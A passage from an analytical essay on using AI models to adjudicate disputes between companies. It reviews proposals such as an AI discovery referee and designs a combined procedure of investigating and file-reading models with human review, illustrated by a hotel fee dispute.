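The redesign helps the accused much less. Wang and colleagues chose not to rely on the accused person's participation, partly because online communities can't easily punish retaliation. One moderator described two feuding users who each created about 100 extra accounts to attack the other. That reason is weaker for two companies with a contract, because they can't disappear so easily. A verdict that orders a company to pay also needs a stronger right of reply than a warning in a chat group does.

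Twelve interviews can show what bothers people about a procedure, but not how common those problems are. Wang and colleagues also didn't build or test their designs, so the study provides no evidence that progressive disclosure makes decisions more accurate or that users would find it fairer.

### An AI referee whose work the parties can check

*The agentic referee* (Schwartz, 2026) proposes a procedure for US courts that relies heavily on the parties' answers. Schwartz is a California judge whose former department had a wait of more than four months for a motion hearing. The paper's example is a dispute over which documents one side must hand over before trial, which can involve hundreds of separate requests.

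If everyone consents, an AI system reads the same filings the judge would read and proposes a ruling on each request, with reasons. Both sides receive exactly what the system produced and can object to any part of it. The judge then independently decides only the challenged points, such as five rulings out of 200.

This procedure lets the parties see the draft ruling, whereas the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator never shows them its draft award. But a ruling that neither side challenges takes effect without a judge checking it, so the procedure depends on the parties being able to recognise a mistake. Schwartz would limit it to cases where both sides have lawyers and roughly equal resources, and would leave the most serious penalties to the judge.

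Schwartz also identifies a possible conflict with California's court rules, which require reasonable steps to verify AI-generated material. Schwartz argues that careful testing of the system, open criticism by both sides and a judge's review of their objections might be enough to meet this requirement. But if the judge has to check the whole proposal before the parties see it, that check will use up most of the time the system saves.

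Schwartz's agentic referee would read the record but could not look for facts outside it. If the hotel left its change history out of the record, the referee would not find it, and the travel firm might not know that anything was missing. Schwartz does not report any test of the idea.

### A combined procedure for the hotel dispute

The referee gives both sides a hearing but can't search, while an investigating model can search but may never hear them. A dispute service could combine the two:

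1. An investigating model receives the contract and a neutral question, such as whether the travel firm owes a fee on any of the 40 reservations. It inspects the records before it reads either company's account, and gives a provisional verdict.
2. A separate model reads what the companies filed and reaches its own verdict without seeing the investigation.
3. The service sends the findings to both companies, along with the queries behind them and any that failed. Each company can comment and ask for further checks.
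4. A fresh copy of the investigating model carries out the reasonable requests, gives reasons for refusing any others, and issues a final verdict on each issue.
5. The service compares this verdict with the one based on the filings. A person decides any issue on which they differ.

The investigating model has to read the message thread, even though it contains statements by both agents, because the message "free cancellation confirmed" is itself the act the companies are arguing about. The service should at first hold back each side's later explanation of what that message meant.

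Here is how the procedure might work if the hotel really had just corrected a mistake in its database.

| Stage | What the model or company does | Amount owed to the hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | The model finds that all 40 rooms had free cancellation until the day after the message | Nothing, provisionally |
| Filings | The other model reads the message and the current terms, and decides that the message covered only the 25 rooms without a fee | $2,250 |
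| The hotel's comment | The hotel asks for a check of the original booking confirmation, and the email provider's copy lists a fee on 15 rooms | Depends on whether the message waived that fee |
| The travel firm's comment | The firm asks what the hotel's agent had opened before it replied, and the log lists all 40 reservations | Nothing, in the investigating model's final verdict |
| Comparison | The two models disagree about what the message covered | A person decides between nothing and $2,250 |

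The hotel's comment did not change the investigating model's result, but it removed a false finding that the hotel had added the fee afterwards. It also reduced the case to one question of interpretation, and the person can hear both companies on that question. The person should read the evidence and comments before seeing either model's verdict.

The two models might also disagree only because a company left something out of its filing. Suppose the travel firm files an incomplete thread and admits after the investigation that a third message exists. A person shouldn't have to decide whether that message exists. The service could ask each company which findings it accepts, then give the accepted facts and the original filings to a fresh copy of the file-reading model. Both verdicts would then start from the agreed facts, and the file-reading model still wouldn't see the other model's conclusions.

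Existing rules offer two models for penalizing a hotel that refuses to open its database. Article 10 of the Prague Rules lets arbitrators draw a conclusion against a party that disobeys an order without good reason. Section 371 of the German code lets a court treat a party's claims about an object as proven if the opponent blocks an inspection it should reasonably have allowed. The service could write a similar rule into its contract with the companies.

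The procedure is weakest when both models make the same mistake. If the hotel had altered the change history and the travel firm had no other record, both models might award the hotel $2,250, and the case would never reach a person. In the desktop tests by Setia and colleagues, the two separate judges disagreed in 24 of 147 cases, and about 15% of the verdicts they agreed on were wrong. At those rates, about 160 of every 1,000 disputes would go to a person, and about 125 of the rest would be decided wrongly. The rates for disputes between companies could be very different, but sending a person only the cases where the models disagree would be a poor way to catch mistakes.

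The service should therefore borrow another rule from the agentic referee and let a party ask a person to review a finding even when the models agree. To keep losing parties from doing this automatically, it could require them to say which finding is wrong and why. A person could also review a random sample of the other cases.

### Which steps have evidence behind them

The case for this procedure is uneven, because some steps come from experiments with models and others from legal practice.

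| Step | Support from experiments | Support from law | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the records first | A model searched less once it had the agent's trajectory | None needed, since the parties respond later | Does this order produce better verdicts? |
| Judge the filings separately | Two separate judges together caught more harm than one judge with both sources | Courts decide from filings every day | Does the advantage remain when the parties write the file? |
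| Let the parties comment and request checks | Judges recovered most of their lost verdicts when they got the missing events back | Germany's section 139 and its rules on court experts | Will parties request the checks that matter? |
| Send disagreements to a person | Harm was real in 14 of 24 disagreements | Judges already rule on objections | Will the person be right more often than the models? |

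The comment step has the strongest legal basis, but the experiments support it only indirectly. Sheshanarayana and Goli knew which events were missing and put them back, whereas a travel firm has to guess what to ask for. Block and Parker's experiment suggests that the firm will do well with a clue about the hidden fact and badly without one, though seeing the model's list of queries might provide that clue.

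Sending disagreements to a person won't necessarily improve the decisions either. Always siding with the judge that found harm would have given the right answer in 14 of those 24 cases (58%), and a human reviewer has to do noticeably better than that to justify the expense.

A developer could adapt Damaska's proposed test to the whole combined procedure, using simulated companies with planted violations. Each company's agent would get only the records that company would have. The developer would compare the procedure with an investigating model alone and a file-reading model alone, then rerun the same cases without the comment step to see whether that step corrects more verdicts than it makes wrong.

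### Does a hearing take too long?

The parties' comments take time, and a company that expects to lose can keep requesting further checks to postpone paying. Arbitrators may tolerate this because they fear a court will annul the award if a party complains of an unfair hearing. Lawyers call this fear "due process paranoia", and Tan and Choo (2019), in *The Prague Rules*, welcome those rules as a possible remedy.

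The investigation adds little delay, since it can run while the companies prepare their filings. The service can limit the comment step by setting a fixed deadline and allowing each company perhaps three requests. Under the Prague Rules, arbitrators should consider setting a cut-off date after which they accept new evidence only in exceptional circumstances, and they may take a party's conduct into account when dividing the costs. If each company had five business days to comment and another five to respond to the extra checks, the step would add two weeks, which seems reasonable for a 6,000-dollar claim.

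It would be excessive for a 150-dollar dispute over a single room, where two days might be enough. The judge can triage cases and reserve the full procedure for larger or doubtful ones. When an agent may still be causing damage, its operator shouldn't wait for anyone's comments before suspending it. The hearing can come afterwards, before anyone has to pay.

### What if the evidence is confidential?

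A right to see the findings could expose the hotel's pricing or its guests' data, and a competitor might start a dispute just to read the findings.

The model can often leave such details out of the findings it reports. Article 4.8 of the Prague Rules also requires the other side to keep non-public documents confidential and use them only in that arbitration, unless the law requires disclosure. It would be safer to show a price list only to the other side's lawyers, as a US court can order, because the firm's staff can't forget a number they have seen.

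Sometimes the secret is the decisive evidence. If the hotel wants to prove that its agent had no authority to waive fees, it can't reasonably keep the agent's instructions on waivers from the travel firm and still win on that point. The service should let the hotel choose between disclosing the relevant lines and not relying on them, because the travel firm should not have to refute a document it has never seen.

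### Will the judge defend its first theory?

A model that investigates and concludes that the hotel cheated may then treat the hotel's explanation as an excuse. Damaska had the same concern about human judges, and Bi and colleagues found that models often close a case on too little evidence. Inviting comments would achieve little if the model had already made up its mind.

The Prague Rules allow arbitrators to tell the parties their preliminary views on the disputed issues and the weight of the evidence, and doing so doesn't by itself count as bias. This lets the hotel challenge those views while it can still affect the outcome. But the rule only protects arbitrators from removal. It doesn't show that arbitrators who announce a view remain willing to change it.

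Suttle and Lillis found that models can also give in too easily when a user replies to their answer. Using a fresh copy of the model for the final verdict should reduce both problems, as long as it receives the findings and comments but not the provisional verdict.

A fresh copy still relies on the records the first one chose. If the first model never opened the booking confirmation and the hotel didn't mention it, the second would work from the same incomplete evidence. The service could have another model investigate independently and tell it to look for evidence against the first model's explanation. That would roughly double the cost of searching, but searches are cheap enough that this is worth trying before paying a person to review the case.
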